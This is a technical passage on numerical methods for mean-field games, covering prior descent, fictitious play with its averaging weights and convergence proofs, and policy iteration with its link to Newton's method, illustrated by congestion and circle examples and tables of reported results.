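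In stationary games, even a very high temperature may not be enough to guarantee convergence. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) studies players who maximise their long-run average reward, and its contraction proof also requires the transitions to depend only weakly on the population. A very high temperature fixes the policy, but when the transitions depend on the population, even one fixed policy can have several stationary mean fields.

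### Prior descent

The bias comes from the pull towards the reference policy, so a better reference policy reduces it. In Cui and Koeppl's *prior descent*, an inner loop runs Boltzmann or entropy-regularised iteration to convergence with a fixed reference policy. An outer loop then makes the resulting policy the new reference and restarts the inner loop.

In the asymmetric congestion game, each outer round adds (2 − 3x)/τ to the log-odds of L, where x is the mass on L at the new fixed point. From a uniform start with τ = 1, the mass on L after each of the first five rounds is 0.571, 0.611, 0.634, 0.647 and 0.655, approaching 2/3. Exploitability after the fifth round is 0.012, lower than at the fixed point for τ = 0.1 with a uniform reference. A temperature of τ = 1 is also high enough for every inner loop to converge without damping.

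The inner loop's contraction guarantee weakens as the method progresses, because the factor (q_max / q_min)² in the bound grows as the reference policy becomes less uniform. On a 50-step epidemic game, Cui and Koeppl found that a fixed temperature did not reliably improve the policy from one outer round to the next. Multiplying the temperature by a constant after each round reduced exploitability to about 0.068, compared with 0.281 for the best temperature with a uniform reference. On the same epidemic model, Guo and Laurière ran several algorithms for similar lengths of time, and none of their prior-descent runs cut exploitability to 1% of its initial value.

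*Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games* (Isobe, Abe and Ariu, 2024) proves convergence for an idealised version in which each round solves the regularised game exactly. It assumes weak monotonicity, Lipschitz rewards, transitions that do not depend on the crowd, and a first reference policy that gives every action positive probability. Under these conditions, the policies converge to the set of equilibria without averaging or lowering the temperature. The proof shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from any equilibrium policy to the current policy never increases, and that it drops each round by at least the amount the new policy loses against the equilibrium mean field. The proof does not specify how to solve the regularised games, and Boltzmann iteration may still cycle when solving them if the temperature is too low. The paper uses a form of mirror descent instead.

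### Run the baseline first

Despite these failures, Magnino and colleagues recommend always running plain fixed-point iteration as a baseline, since a more elaborate method may only add complexity if the baseline solves the game in a few rounds. In their tests on randomly generated games with 25 states and 10 actions, fixed-point iteration reached a mean final exploitability below 0.001 in both groups of ten games, while online mirror descent ended above 1.4. Fixed-point iteration was less reliable on games with five states and five actions, where the mean was 0.07 in one group and 1.65 in the other. In the second group the standard deviation was twice the mean, which suggests that the method failed badly on a few games.

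With a fixed tie-breaking rule, comparing each new policy with all the earlier ones is enough to decide when to stop the test. If the new policy equals the one just before it, it is an equilibrium policy. If it equals an older one, the run is in a cycle and further rounds will only repeat it. The states where the action changes during the cycle are a good place to look for an equilibrium that mixes actions.

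## Fictitious play

In the congestion game, damping with a constant weight α leaves the population oscillating at a distance of about α/4 from the equilibrium. Fictitious play lowers the weight each round, so the oscillation dies out. George Brown introduced the method in 1951 for a few players who repeat the same game, each choosing a best response to the average of the others' past actions. Pierre Cardaliaguet and Saeed Hadikhanloo extended it to mean-field games in *Learning in Mean Field Games: The Fictitious Play* (2017).

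### The algorithm

Start from some policy, usually the one that picks every action with equal probability. Let ρ⁰ be the mean field it produces, recorded as the share of players in each state taking each action at each time. The running average ρ̄ starts at ρ⁰. Round k = 1, 2, 3, … then has three steps:

1. Compute a best response πᵏ to ρ̄ with one backward sweep.
2. Compute the mean field ρᵏ = M(πᵏ) with one forward sweep.
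3. Replace ρ̄ with k/(k+1) · ρ̄ + 1/(k+1) · ρᵏ.

After the last round, compute the policy

π̄ₜ(a | s) = ρ̄ₜ(s, a) / Σ ρ̄ₜ(s, a′), with the sum over all a′,

and return π̄ together with ρ̄. In a state to which ρ̄ gives no mass, any action will do. The weights make ρ̄ the plain average of ρ⁰, …, ρᵏ, so a program has to store ρ̄ but none of the past policies.

Implementations differ in whether they keep the initial guess in the average. In Guo and Laurière's pseudocode, the first response has a weight of 1, which erases the initial guess, but in their crowd-motion experiments the initial policy keeps a weight of 1/(k+1). Keeping it helps when the reward contains the logarithm of the crowd distribution, as in the beach game. A uniform initial policy puts some mass on every reachable state, so the average does too, and the reward stays finite.

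The early rounds have large weights and can ruin a good initial guess. If 51% of the players start on L in the congestion game, the exploitability is 0.010. The best response is R, which gets a weight of 1/2 in the first round, so the mass on L falls to 0.255 and the exploitability rises to 0.365. A user who trusts the guess can treat it as the result of k₀ earlier rounds and use the weight 1/(k + k₀) instead.

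### The congestion game round by round

Suppose 90% of the players start on L. The best response is to go right, so the first round averages 0.9 with 0 and the mass on L becomes 0.45. L is now less crowded than R, so the best response is to go left, and the second round gives 2/3 × 0.45 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.633. The best response keeps alternating from there.

| Round k | Best response | Average mass on L | Exploitability of the average |
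|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| 1 | R | 0.45 | 0.055 |
| 2 | L | 0.633 | 0.169 |
| 3 | R | 0.475 | 0.026 |
| 4 | L | 0.58 | 0.093 |
| 5 | R | 0.483 | 0.017 |
| 10 | L | 0.536 | 0.039 |
| 100 | L | 0.504 | 0.0040 |
| 1,000 | L | 0.5004 | 0.00040 |

After round k, the average mass on L is exactly 1/2 + 0.4/(k+1) if k is even and 1/2 − 0.1/(k+1) if k is odd. Exploitability is therefore close to 0.4/k after even rounds and 0.1/k after odd ones. It falls like 1/k overall but rises in every second round, so it makes sense to keep the least exploitable average found so far.

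As with damping, the latest best response still has an exploitability of 1 in every round, so a program has to return the average.

If transitions do not depend on the population, monitoring the exploitability of the average ρ̄ takes almost no extra computation, because the next round computes the best response to ρ̄ anyway. The population's average reward is Σ ρ̄ₜ(s, a) rₜ(s, a, ρ̄ₜ), summed over all t, s and a.

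### Why the average policy needs occupancy weights

The formula for π̄ weights each past policy by how many players were in the state when they used it. It is equivalent to

π̄ₜ(a | s) = Σ μₜⁱ(s) πₜⁱ(a | s) / Σ μₜⁱ(s), with both sums over the rounds i = 0, …, k,

where μₜⁱ(s) is the share of players in state s at time t in round i. Averaging the action probabilities with equal weights is a common mistake, and it produces a different population.

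Suppose players first aim for state A or state B and miss with probability 0.1. Under one policy, players aim for A and take action a there, so 90% of them reach A. Under another, they aim for B and take action b if they land in A, so 10% reach A. Averaged over the two policies, 45% of the population is in A taking a and 5% is in A taking b, so a player in A should take a with probability 0.9. Weighting the two policies equally in A would give a probability of 0.5 and put 25% of the population on each action. If a and b lead to different states, every later distribution would also be wrong.

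Perrin and colleagues prove that the occupancy-weighted policy produces exactly the averaged mean field when transitions do not depend on the population. Each round satisfies

μₜ₊₁ⁱ(s′) = Σ ρₜⁱ(s, a) Pₜ(s′ | s, a), with the sum over all s and a.

This equation is linear in ρⁱ, so averaging both sides over the rounds shows that ρ̄ satisfies it too. Since ρ̄ₜ(s, a) = μ̄ₜ(s) π̄ₜ(a | s), where μ̄ is the average state distribution, μ̄ satisfies the forward equation for a population that follows π̄.

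The argument fails when the transitions depend on the mean field, because P then differs from round to round. Take a game in which players choose L or R, and each reaches a good state with probability one minus the fraction of players who made the same choice. If everyone plays L in the first round, nobody reaches the good state. The best response is R, and when everyone plays R in the second round, again nobody reaches it. The averaged mean field now has half the players on each side and nobody in the good state. But if the population follows the averaged policy, or any other policy that splits players evenly, half of them reach the good state, so no policy produces the averaged mean field.

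Guo and Laurière therefore treat the averaged mean field as the main output and the policy as useful mainly once it is nearly consistent with that mean field. In such games, a user should run π̄ forward and compute its exploitability against M(π̄), because ρ̄ may be a population distribution that cannot occur.

### Why exploitability falls in monotone games

Perrin and colleagues analyse fictitious play in continuous time and prove that exploitability falls at least as fast as 1/t in a monotone game. For a one-shot game, the proof takes only a few lines.

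Let μ be the average mean field, r(a, μ) the reward of action a, and b a best response to μ, written as a distribution over actions. A round of the algorithm moves the average by (b − μ)/(k+1). Replacing k + 1 by a continuous time t that starts at 1 gives

v(a) = dμ(a)/dt = [b(a) − μ(a)] / t.

The exploitability of μ is

φ = Σ b(a) r(a, μ) − Σ μ(a) r(a, μ).

Now differentiate φ with respect to t. The change in b contributes nothing, because b only has mass on actions with the highest reward and can only switch between actions that tie at that moment. What remains is the change in the rewards and the change in μ:

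dφ/dt = Σ [b(a) − μ(a)] dr(a, μ)/dt − Σ v(a) r(a, μ).

By the definition of v, the last sum equals Σ [b(a) − μ(a)] r(a, μ) / t, which is φ/t. In the first sum, b(a) − μ(a) equals t v(a). The rewards change at the rate dr(a, μ)/dt = Σ G(a, c) v(c), where the sum is over the actions c and G is the Jacobian of the rewards. Together this gives

dφ/dt = −φ/t + t Σ v(a) G(a, c) v(c), with the sum over all a and c.

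The entries of v sum to zero, because the masses in μ always add up to one. The last term is therefore the quadratic form that decides whether a game is monotone, and in a weakly monotone game it cannot be positive. It follows that dφ/dt ≤ −φ/t. Then the product tφ never increases, since its derivative is φ + t dφ/dt ≤ 0, and so

φ(t) ≤ φ(1)/t.

Strict monotonicity makes the quadratic form negative, so exploitability falls faster. If the form is positive, as in rock-paper-scissors when a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it, it pushes exploitability up and the bound no longer holds.

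The proof for longer games follows the same steps, with the flow of state-action distributions in place of μ. It requires transitions that do not depend on the population, as does the proof that the equilibrium is unique. Perrin and colleagues also assume that the reward splits into ψ(s, a) + g(s, μ), which reduces the second term to the quadratic form of g at each time step. They prove the same rate for discounted games and for games with *common noise*, meaning random events that affect all players at once, such as the bar on the beach closing. With common noise, policies must depend on the events so far. *Learning Discrete-Time Major-Minor Mean Field Games* (2023) extends the argument to a crowd that faces one influential player, by proving the inequality for the sum of the crowd's exploitability and that player's.

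### From continuous time back to rounds

Continuous fictitious play differs from the algorithm even in the congestion game. If 90% of the mass starts on L, the mass on L is 0.9/t until it falls to 1/2 at t = 1.8. Both actions then tie and the average can stay there, so the flow reaches the exact equilibrium in finite time. The algorithm overshoots in every round because its steps are finite. Its 1/k rate in this game comes entirely from this overshooting, which the continuous-time proof does not cover.

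The bound itself can fail in discrete rounds. With 51% starting on L, the flow would never exceed 0.0102/t, but the algorithm jumps to 0.365 in its first round. The reason is that the best response can switch during a round. For linear rewards, a round with weight δ lowers exploitability by δφ, as in the continuous proof, but a switch from b to b⁺ can add as much as

δ Σ [b⁺(a) − b(a)] G(a, c) [b(c) − μ(c)], with the sum over all a and c.

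This has the same order in δ as the decrease, so adding up the rounds does not give a rate.

Perrin and colleagues conjecture that the discrete algorithm converges at a rate of 1/√k in monotone games, by analogy with Samuel Karlin's conjecture about two-player zero-sum games. The analogy is also a reason for caution, because in 2014 Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan published a counterexample to the strong form of Karlin's conjecture, which allows arbitrary tie-breaking.

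Perrin and colleagues ran the discrete algorithm on the beach game with 15 time steps, and on a game with 100 states and 30 time steps in which players want to stay close to the population's average position. With exact best responses, exploitability fell at a rate close to 1/k in both games, which looks better than the conjecture. It fell more slowly when they used Q-learning to learn the best responses from simulated play. They also ran a version of the beach game with common noise, in which the bar closes halfway through with probability 1/2. The computed crowd thins out around the bar before the closing time, and its low exploitability shows that this is close to an equilibrium.

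Replacing the best response with a softmax of the optimal Q-function gives *softmax fictitious play*. This smooths the switching, but at a fixed temperature the average approaches a softmax fixed point instead of an equilibrium. In the congestion game with a doubled penalty on R, a temperature of 0.1 leaves an exploitability of 0.021, while exact fictitious play from a uniform start stays below that from round 24 on. In Guo and Laurière's concert-room experiments, exact fictitious play also had a lower exploitability after 1,000 rounds than the softmax version at temperature 0.1, both with and without random movement.

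Some users want the regularised equilibrium itself because it is unique. *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping* (2025) proves that, under the Lasry–Lions condition, fictitious play converges to this equilibrium in games where players decide when to stop.

### Potential games and the Frank–Wolfe method

If the game has a potential F, fictitious play is the *Frank–Wolfe method* (1956), also called the conditional gradient method, applied to F. This method maximises a function over a convex set. At each step, it finds the point of the set where the function's linear approximation at the current point is largest, and moves part of the way there.

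In a one-shot potential game, the derivative of the potential F with respect to μ(a) is the reward r(a, μ). The linear approximation of F at μ is therefore largest at a distribution b that maximises Σ b(a) r(a, μ), which is a best response to μ. The averaging step of fictitious play moves μ part of the way to b. With several time steps, the state-action flows form a polytope, and a backward sweep maximises the linear approximation over it. Guo and Laurière credit this interpretation for finite games to Matthieu Geist and colleagues.

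The gain that the linear approximation promises, Σ [b(a) − μ(a)] r(a, μ), is the exploitability φ. For a concave F, the approximation lies above the function, so φ is also an upper bound on the *gap* h = max F − F(μ). This makes the standard convergence proof short. If C bounds the curvature of F, a step with weight δ satisfies

F(μ + δ(b − μ)) ≥ F(μ) + δφ − ½Cδ².

Since φ ≥ h, the new gap is at most (1 − δ)h + ½Cδ². With the weight 1/(k+1), summing over the rounds gives

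hₖ ≤ [h₀ + ½C ln(k+1)] / (k+1).

The weight 2/(k+2), the usual choice for Frank–Wolfe, removes the logarithm.

The inequality also bounds exploitability. A step cannot raise F by more than h, so choosing δ = φ/C gives φ²/(2C) ≤ h whenever φ ≤ C. Hence φ ≤ √(2Ch), and a gap of order 1/k only guarantees an exploitability of order 1/√k. *Generalized conditional gradient and learning in potential mean field games* (Bonnans, Lavigne and Pfeiffer, 2021) proves both rates in continuous time and space for the weight 2/(k+2), and proves them up to logarithmic factors for 1/(k+1). In the congestion game, the gap is the squared distance from the even split. It falls like 1/k² and exploitability falls like 1/k, so both fall faster than guaranteed, but exploitability still scales as the square root of the gap.

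Fictitious play also works when the potential is not concave, although without a rate. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo prove that in a potential game every limit point of the averages is an equilibrium. The idea carries over to one-shot games with a smooth potential. Adding up the inequality above over all rounds gives

Σ φₖ/(k+1) ≤ max F − F(μ₀) + ½C Σ 1/(k+1)².

The right-hand side is finite, so the sum on the left is too. The average changes by O(1/k) in round k, so exploitability does too. If exploitability exceeds 2ε in round k, it stays above ε for a number of rounds proportional to k, and those rounds add at least a fixed positive amount to the sum. This can happen only finitely often for any ε > 0, so exploitability converges to zero.

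This covers the coordination game, which is the reverse of monotone. Which of its equilibria the method reaches depends on the starting point.

### Other weights

The weight 1/(k+1) is the traditional choice and often a slow one. In a paper with the same title, Lavigne and Pfeiffer (2022) show that the weight p/(k+p) shrinks the gap like 1/kᵖ for any p > 0, which includes fictitious play at p = 1. The constant in front grows like pᵖ times an exponential in p, so a very large p does not pay. If each round instead chooses its weight adaptively, the gap shrinks geometrically. They analyse three such rules:

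- *Line search* picks the weight that improves the potential most.
- A cheaper version tries smaller and smaller weights until the potential improves enough.
- The *exploitability-based* rule needs no trials. It divides exploitability by a bound on how strongly the rewards react to the move.

In the test problem, players on a two-dimensional torus move towards a low-cost region and pay a price proportional to the population's average velocity. The table shows how many seconds each rule took to reach two levels of exploitability.

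| Weight in round k | Seconds to 0.001 | Seconds to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(k+1), fictitious play | 345.8 | 3,379.4 |
| 2/(k+2) | 27.4 | 85.3 |
| 5/(k+5) | 11.1 | 17.0 |
| 10/(k+10) | 13.9 | 15.6 |
| (k+1)^(−0.9) | 42.5 | 132.4 |
| (k+1)^(−0.6) | 10.3 | 12.4 |
| Exploitability-based | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Line search, tolerance 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

In the first row, ten times the accuracy took about ten times as long, as expected from a 1/k rate. Weights that shrink more slowly reduce the influence of the early rounds faster, but Lavigne and Pfeiffer saw no convergence within 250 rounds when the exponent was closer to zero than −0.6.

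These gains depend on the best response approaching the current average as exploitability goes to zero. This happens under Lavigne and Pfeiffer's assumptions of random movement and strongly convex costs of moving, but not in finite games. In the congestion game, the best response is always half of the population away from the even split, so its alternation determines the error. For p > 1, the distance from equilibrium is eventually about p/(4k). With p = 2, the mass on L ends up about 0.5/k above or below one half, compared with 0.4/k above and 0.1/k below for p = 1. There is therefore little reason to raise p in a finite game whose equilibrium mixes actions.

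Adaptive weights can still help. If the mass on L starts at 0.9, line search on the potential picks the weight 4/9, which brings the mass to the equilibrium value 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5 in one round. This one-round convergence is special to two actions, where the segment towards the best response passes through the equilibrium. For concave potentials on a polytope, the general guaranteed rate remains 1/k.

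### Convergence without a potential

Line search on F requires the game to have a potential. In *Convergence Analysis and Acceleration of Fictitious Play for General Mean-Field Games*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) use exploitability in place of F and give explicit rates for continuous-time games that need not have a potential. They assume monotone interaction costs and a form of convexity in the cost of moving.

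Their explanation of why averaging helps is geometric: the current distribution and the best response lie on opposite sides of the equilibrium. The one-shot case is easy to check. Let μ* be an equilibrium and b a best response to μ. Then b earns at least as much as μ* against μ, and μ* earns at least as much as b against μ*. Adding the two inequalities gives

Σ [b(a) − μ*(a)] [r(a, μ) − r(a, μ*)] ≥ 0.

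In the congestion game r(a, μ) = −μ(a), so b − μ* and μ − μ* point in opposite directions. A full step from μ to b overshoots the equilibrium, but a partial step can land near it.

The rate again depends on the weights, and under the paper's assumptions suitable weights make convergence geometric. Yu and colleagues find them with a backtracking search that starts from a large weight and reduces it until it passes a test that does not involve a potential. Each test that needs the exploitability of a trial average requires computing an extra best response, so the search is worthwhile only if it saves more rounds than it adds.

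In *Learning Controls in Mean Field Games*, Meynard (2026) has players average their *controls*, the numerical actions they take along each random path, instead of averaging distributions. Players then recompute the distribution that the averaged control produces. Suppose each player moved one unit left in half of the past rounds and one unit right in the other half. Averaging distributions gives a crowd that splits in two, while averaging controls gives a crowd that stands still. Averaging controls always gives a distribution that a policy can produce, which averaging distributions does not guarantee.

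Meynard proves convergence to the set of equilibria, in a weak sense, for potential games in which a player's cost depends on the joint distribution of states and actions. The result allows common noise and does not need monotonicity, which earlier results for fictitious play with common noise, such as that of Perrin and colleagues, required. It does need costs that are convex in the state and the action, and strongly convex in the action, and it gives no convergence rate. The method does not apply to finite games such as the congestion game, because players there cannot choose an action halfway between left and right.

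### What it costs

Every round needs an exact best response. In a finite-horizon game with a known model, this takes little computation, because one backward sweep finds the best response in about as many operations as it takes to evaluate a given policy. With T time steps, S states, A actions and arbitrary transitions, each sweep takes on the order of T · S² · A operations. In a discounted stationary game, a best response is itself the limit of repeated sweeps. With a discount factor of 0.99, each sweep is only guaranteed to shrink the error by 1%, so cutting it by a factor of a thousand can take nearly 700 sweeps.

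When the model is unknown, a learning algorithm computes the best response, which is then only approximate. Yu and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which Romuald Elie and colleagues studied how these errors accumulate and found that fictitious play remains effective. In high-dimensional spaces, even an approximate best response takes a lot of computation, so *High-dimensional Mean-Field Games by Particle-based Flow Matching* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to search for an improvement near the current solution.

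Fictitious play is also slow because it gives every round equal weight in the average. By round 1,000 a new best response has a weight of 0.1%, and a poor response from round 5 counts just as much. Even when the 1/k rate holds, each further digit of accuracy takes about ten times as many rounds. Besides changing the weights, one can reduce the computation in the early rounds. Yu and colleagues solve the game on a coarse grid first, use the result as the initial guess on a finer one, and repeat until the grid is fine enough.

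Fictitious play can also work without exact best responses. *Provable Fictitious Play for General Mean-Field Games* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies stationary games and updates the policy and the mean field in a single loop. Each round evaluates the current policy against the current mean field, improves the policy by one small regularised step, and moves the mean field slightly towards the one the policy produces. With suitable step sizes, the method converges to the regularised equilibrium at a rate of T^(−1/5) after T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. This guaranteed rate is much slower than 1/T, but each round requires one policy evaluation instead of solving a full decision problem.

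## Policy iteration

Policy iteration improves the current policy by one step per round, whereas fictitious play solves a complete decision problem each time. This takes less computation when best responses are hard to compute. Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard introduced policy iteration for a single decision-maker around 1960, and Cacace, Camilli and Goffi (2020) extended it to mean-field games in *A policy iteration method for Mean Field Games*.

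### One decision-maker

Suppose rewards and transitions are fixed. Start from any policy π and repeat two steps:

1. *Evaluate*: compute the Q-function of π.
2. *Improve*: at every time and state, switch to an action with the highest Q-value, keeping the current action if it ties.

The new policy π′ is *greedy* with respect to the Q-function of π. It earns at least as much as π, because

J(π′) − J(π) = Σ μ′ₜ(s) π′ₜ(a | s) [Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s)], with the sum over all t, s and a,

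where Q and V belong to the old policy π, and μ′ₜ is the distribution of the player's state under the new one. Vₜ(s) is an average of the Q-values in state s and π′ picks the largest, so no term is negative. If the improvement step changes nothing, π already takes the best action everywhere and is optimal. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so the method reaches an optimal one after finitely many rounds.

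Policy iteration reduces computation through its evaluation step. In a stationary discounted problem with S states, this step solves S linear equations, whereas finding the optimal value function requires solving equations that contain a maximum. With a finite horizon and a known model, policy iteration doesn't reduce computation, because a single backward sweep already finds the optimal policy. Policy iteration first corrects the last decision, then the one before it, and may need as many rounds as there are decision times.

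### The mean-field version

Start from any policy π⁰. Round k has three steps:

1. Compute the mean field μᵏ = M(πᵏ).
2. Hold μᵏ fixed and compute the Q-function Qᵏ of πᵏ against it.
3. Let πᵏ⁺¹ be a greedy policy for Qᵏ.

If πᵏ⁺¹ = πᵏ, the policy is optimal against the mean field it produces, so the run has found an equilibrium. While the mean field is fixed, the player faces an ordinary decision problem, so the improvement guarantee holds and πᵏ⁺¹ does at least as well as πᵏ against μᵏ. *Deep Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional Mean-Field Games with Regenerative Reformulation* (2026), for example, derives its evaluation and improvement steps with the equilibrium distribution as a given parameter.

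The next round, however, evaluates πᵏ⁺¹ against μᵏ⁺¹, which is a different decision problem. With π for the old policy and π′ for the new one, the population's reward changes by

J(π′; M(π′)) − J(π; M(π)) = [J(π′; M(π)) − J(π; M(π))] + [J(π′; M(π′)) − J(π′; M(π))].

The improvement step ensures that the first bracket is not negative. The second bracket is the effect of everyone else switching too, and it can have either sign. In the congestion game with 60% of the players on L, the average reward is −0.52 and going right earns −0.4, so the first bracket is 0.12. Once everyone goes right, each player earns −1, so the second bracket is −0.6 and the average reward falls by 0.48.

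Monotonicity does not restore the guarantee. In a weakly monotone game,

J(π′; M(π′)) − J(π; M(π′)) ≤ J(π′; M(π)) − J(π; M(π)).

When everyone adopts the new policy, its advantage over the old one therefore never grows and may become negative. Laurière, Song and Tang (2021) argue heuristically in *Policy iteration method for time-dependent Mean Field Games systems with non-separable Hamiltonians* that steady improvement is lost because each player solves an optimisation problem, while an equilibrium is a fixed point.

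In a one-shot game, the Q-value of an action is its reward, whichever policy the method evaluates. The greedy policy is therefore a best response to the current mean field, and policy iteration is the same as repeated best response. It alternates between "always left" and "always right" in the congestion game and cycles in rock-paper-scissors. In a longer game, the two methods differ only in the decisions before the last one, because in both the last decision is always a best response to the latest mean field.

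### Convergence in continuous time

The published convergence results concern games in which players move continuously through space and choose their velocity. In these games, a best response is found by solving the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation*, a nonlinear counterpart of the backward sweep that takes a maximum. This equation and the *Fokker–Planck equation*, which describes how the population moves, are both linear when the policy is fixed. One round of policy iteration therefore solves two linear equations in turn and then updates the velocity at each point. The papers that prove these results minimise costs instead of maximising rewards.

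Cacace and colleagues assume that players move with noise and that each player's cost is the sum of a movement cost and a bounded, continuous function F of the local density. They state that a subsequence of the rounds converges to an equilibrium, and that the whole sequence converges if F is strictly monotone. The theorem covers movement costs that are quadratic or follow another power law, allows any bounded starting policy, and gives no convergence rate.

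The proof has a gap. It selects a subsequence of rounds along which the value functions and densities converge, then takes the limit in the equations. But the policy in round k comes from the value function of round k − 1, and the proof does not show that rounds k − 1 and k have the same limit. For example, a run that alternates between two densities has convergent subsequences, but its consecutive rounds have different limits.

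A small example shows that such alternation can prevent convergence. Players move on a circle of length 1 and minimize their long-run average cost. A player at position x has velocity −q(x), plus noise of strength ε, and a running cost of ½q(x)² + F(m(x)), where m is the population density. If F is increasing, the only equilibrium has uniform density m = 1 and q = 0. For a small deviation from this policy, q(x) = a sin(2πx), we keep only terms proportional to a.

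1. The population settles where noise balances steering, which gives m(x) = 1 + a cos(2πx) / (2πε).
2. The cost at x changes by F′(1) times the deviation of m, so the linear value equation gives u(x) = F′(1) a cos(2πx) / (8π³ε²), up to a constant.
3. The improved policy is the slope of u, which is −κ a sin(2πx) with κ = F′(1) / (4π²ε²).

Each round multiplies the wave by −κ, so the wave flips sign, as in the congestion game. It dies out, and the method works, when κ is below 1. With F(m) = m/(1 + m), which is increasing and bounded, and ε = 0.05, κ is about 2.5. The wave then grows in each round and the method moves away from the only equilibrium, so the theorem's claim about strictly monotone games is false as stated.

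### Weak interaction and short horizons

Camilli and Tang (2021), in *Rates of convergence for the policy iteration method for Mean Field Games*, multiply the crowd's effect on costs by a constant σ. They show that the value functions uⁿ and densities mⁿ of successive rounds satisfy, in suitable norms,

‖uⁿ⁺¹ − uⁿ‖ ≤ C (‖uⁿ − uⁿ⁻¹‖² + σ ‖mⁿ⁺¹ − mⁿ‖).

The squared term comes from evaluating a policy that is not yet optimal, and the σ term comes from the moving crowd. When σ = 0, only the squared term remains. The method then improves the value function in every round and converges quadratically near the solution, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles per round.

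For σ > 0, the change in the density is at most proportional to ‖uⁿ − uⁿ⁻¹‖. If σ is below some threshold, the changes shrink by a constant factor once they are small enough, so convergence is linear and each round adds a roughly constant number of correct digits. Camilli and Tang do not compute the threshold. Their estimate alone proves the linear rate for any run whose changes become small, but they rely on the theorem of Cacace and colleagues to show that this happens.

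Laurière, Song and Tang prove, without assuming monotonicity, that one round is a contraction if the horizon T is short enough, so convergence is again linear. Their result allows *non-separable* costs, where crowding changes the cost of moving.

They also measured how short the horizon must be in one example. Players start in the middle of a circle and want to end near one of two targets. Moving at velocity q costs ½(1 + 4m)^β q², being in a crowd of density m costs ζm, and the noise is ε = 0.05. They ran the method for 16 combinations of ζ and β.

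The wave calculation explains the results surprisingly well. In an even crowd, the movement cost is 5^β times larger than without crowding, so players steer 5^β times less and κ = ζ / (5^β · 4π²ε²). With a finite horizon the wave has less time to build up. Solving the two linear equations over time shows that, for κ between 1 and 4, the wave grows only if T exceeds

(π − arctan √(κ − 1)) / (4π²ε √(κ − 1)).

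In all ten combinations with κ below 1, the method converged at horizons up to 50. The table shows the other six.

| ζ | β | κ | Predicted longest horizon | Longest horizon in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.12 | 4.14 | below 4.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.18 | 3.32 | below 3.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.22 | 2.95 | below 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.62 | 1.59 | below 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.68 | 1.51 | below 1.5 |
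| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.24 | 1.05 | below 1.1 |

The prediction is accurate to within about 0.1, even though it ignores the targets and the uneven start. A stronger dislike of crowds makes the method less stable, while a higher penalty for moving through crowds makes it more stable because players react less.

With non-separable costs, the density directly affects which velocity is best. Laurière, Song and Tang therefore propose a variant that updates the policy a second time in each round, after computing the new density and before evaluating the policy. In a two-dimensional example, this variant took 29 rounds to reduce the change in density per round to 10⁻⁸, compared with 37 for the basic version.

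### The link to Newton's method

Newton's method solves a system of equations by repeatedly solving its linear approximation at the current guess. For a single decision-maker, policy iteration is Newton's method applied to the equation for the optimal value function, which is why it converges quadratically.

A mean-field game adds a second equation, for the population. A full Newton step solves both linearised equations together and accounts for how costs react to a change in the density and how the density reacts to a change in the value function. Cacace and colleagues, and Camilli and Tang, show that policy iteration is a Newton step without these two reactions. The dropped terms shrink only in proportion to the remaining error, so convergence is linear instead of quadratic. On the circle, omitting them produces the factor −κ, whereas a full Newton step removes a small wave almost completely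 in one round, whatever the value of κ.

Newton's method needs fewer rounds than policy iteration, but each round takes longer. Cacace and colleagues compared the two on a stationary game with F(m) = m² and ε = 0.3. The wave calculation gives κ ≈ 0.56 for this game if the costs do not depend on position. Newton's method took 5 rounds and policy iteration took 24 or 25. The table gives total computing times in seconds.

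| Grid points | Newton's method | Policy iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.034 | 0.079 |
| 2,000 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 5,000 | 68 | 43 |
| 10,000 | 619 | 198 |

Policy iteration is faster on fine grids because it solves two smaller linear systems instead of one large one. This test somewhat favours policy iteration because the improvement step has an explicit formula here.

Newton's method also needs a good starting point. *Approximation and perturbations of stable solutions to a stationary mean field game* (2024) proves that it converges faster than linearly from starting points close to a stable equilibrium, meaning one where the linearised equations have only the zero solution. Convergence is quadratic if the costs depend more smoothly on the density. *Newton iterations and semi-Lagrangian schemes for mean field games of controls* (Zorkot, 2026) proves local quadratic convergence for games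 in which players react to the average velocity of others nearby. In a test where players strongly align with one another, full Newton updates produced negative densities. A reduced version, which keeps the density nonnegative by construction, still converged quadratically in its final rounds.

### Smoothed policy iteration

Averaging stabilises policy iteration, as it does repeated best response. On the circle, if each round moves the policy only a fraction δ of the way to the greedy one, the wave is multiplied by 1 − δ(1 + κ) instead of −κ. It then shrinks whenever δ < 2/(1 + κ), which for κ = 2.5 means any δ below 0.57.

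Tang and Song (2022), in *Learning optimal policies in potential Mean Field Games*, analyse two versions with the weight δ = 2/(n + 2) in round n. The first averages velocities and evaluates the averaged policy against the density that policy produces. The second averages densities and flows, as fictitious play does, and evaluates the policy that corresponds to those averages. Each round of either version solves only linear equations, whereas a round of fictitious play solves a nonlinear one.

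If the game has a potential and is monotone, both versions converge to the equilibrium from any starting policy. If it has a potential but is not monotone, every limit point is still an equilibrium. The proof resembles the one for fictitious play in potential games, but uses the mean squared difference between the greedy and averaged policies instead of exploitability. Successive policies also differ by at most a constant times 1/n, which fills the gap in the proof for the unsmoothed method.

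For games with several equilibria, Tang and Song state that a run converges to a stable equilibrium if it starts close enough. This claim is too broad, because their definition of stable again requires only that the linearised equations have no nonzero solution, and the method moves away from some equilibria that meet it. For example, if players on the circle like company and κ = −2, the even crowd meets the definition, but each smoothed round multiplies the wave by 1 + δ.

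In their tests, convergence was sublinear, and neither version was clearly faster. The shrinking weights explain the sublinear convergence, at least on the circle, where a constant weight of δ = 2/(2 + κ) multiplies the amplitude of waves of every length by at most κ/(2 + κ) per round, which is 0.56 for κ = 2.5.

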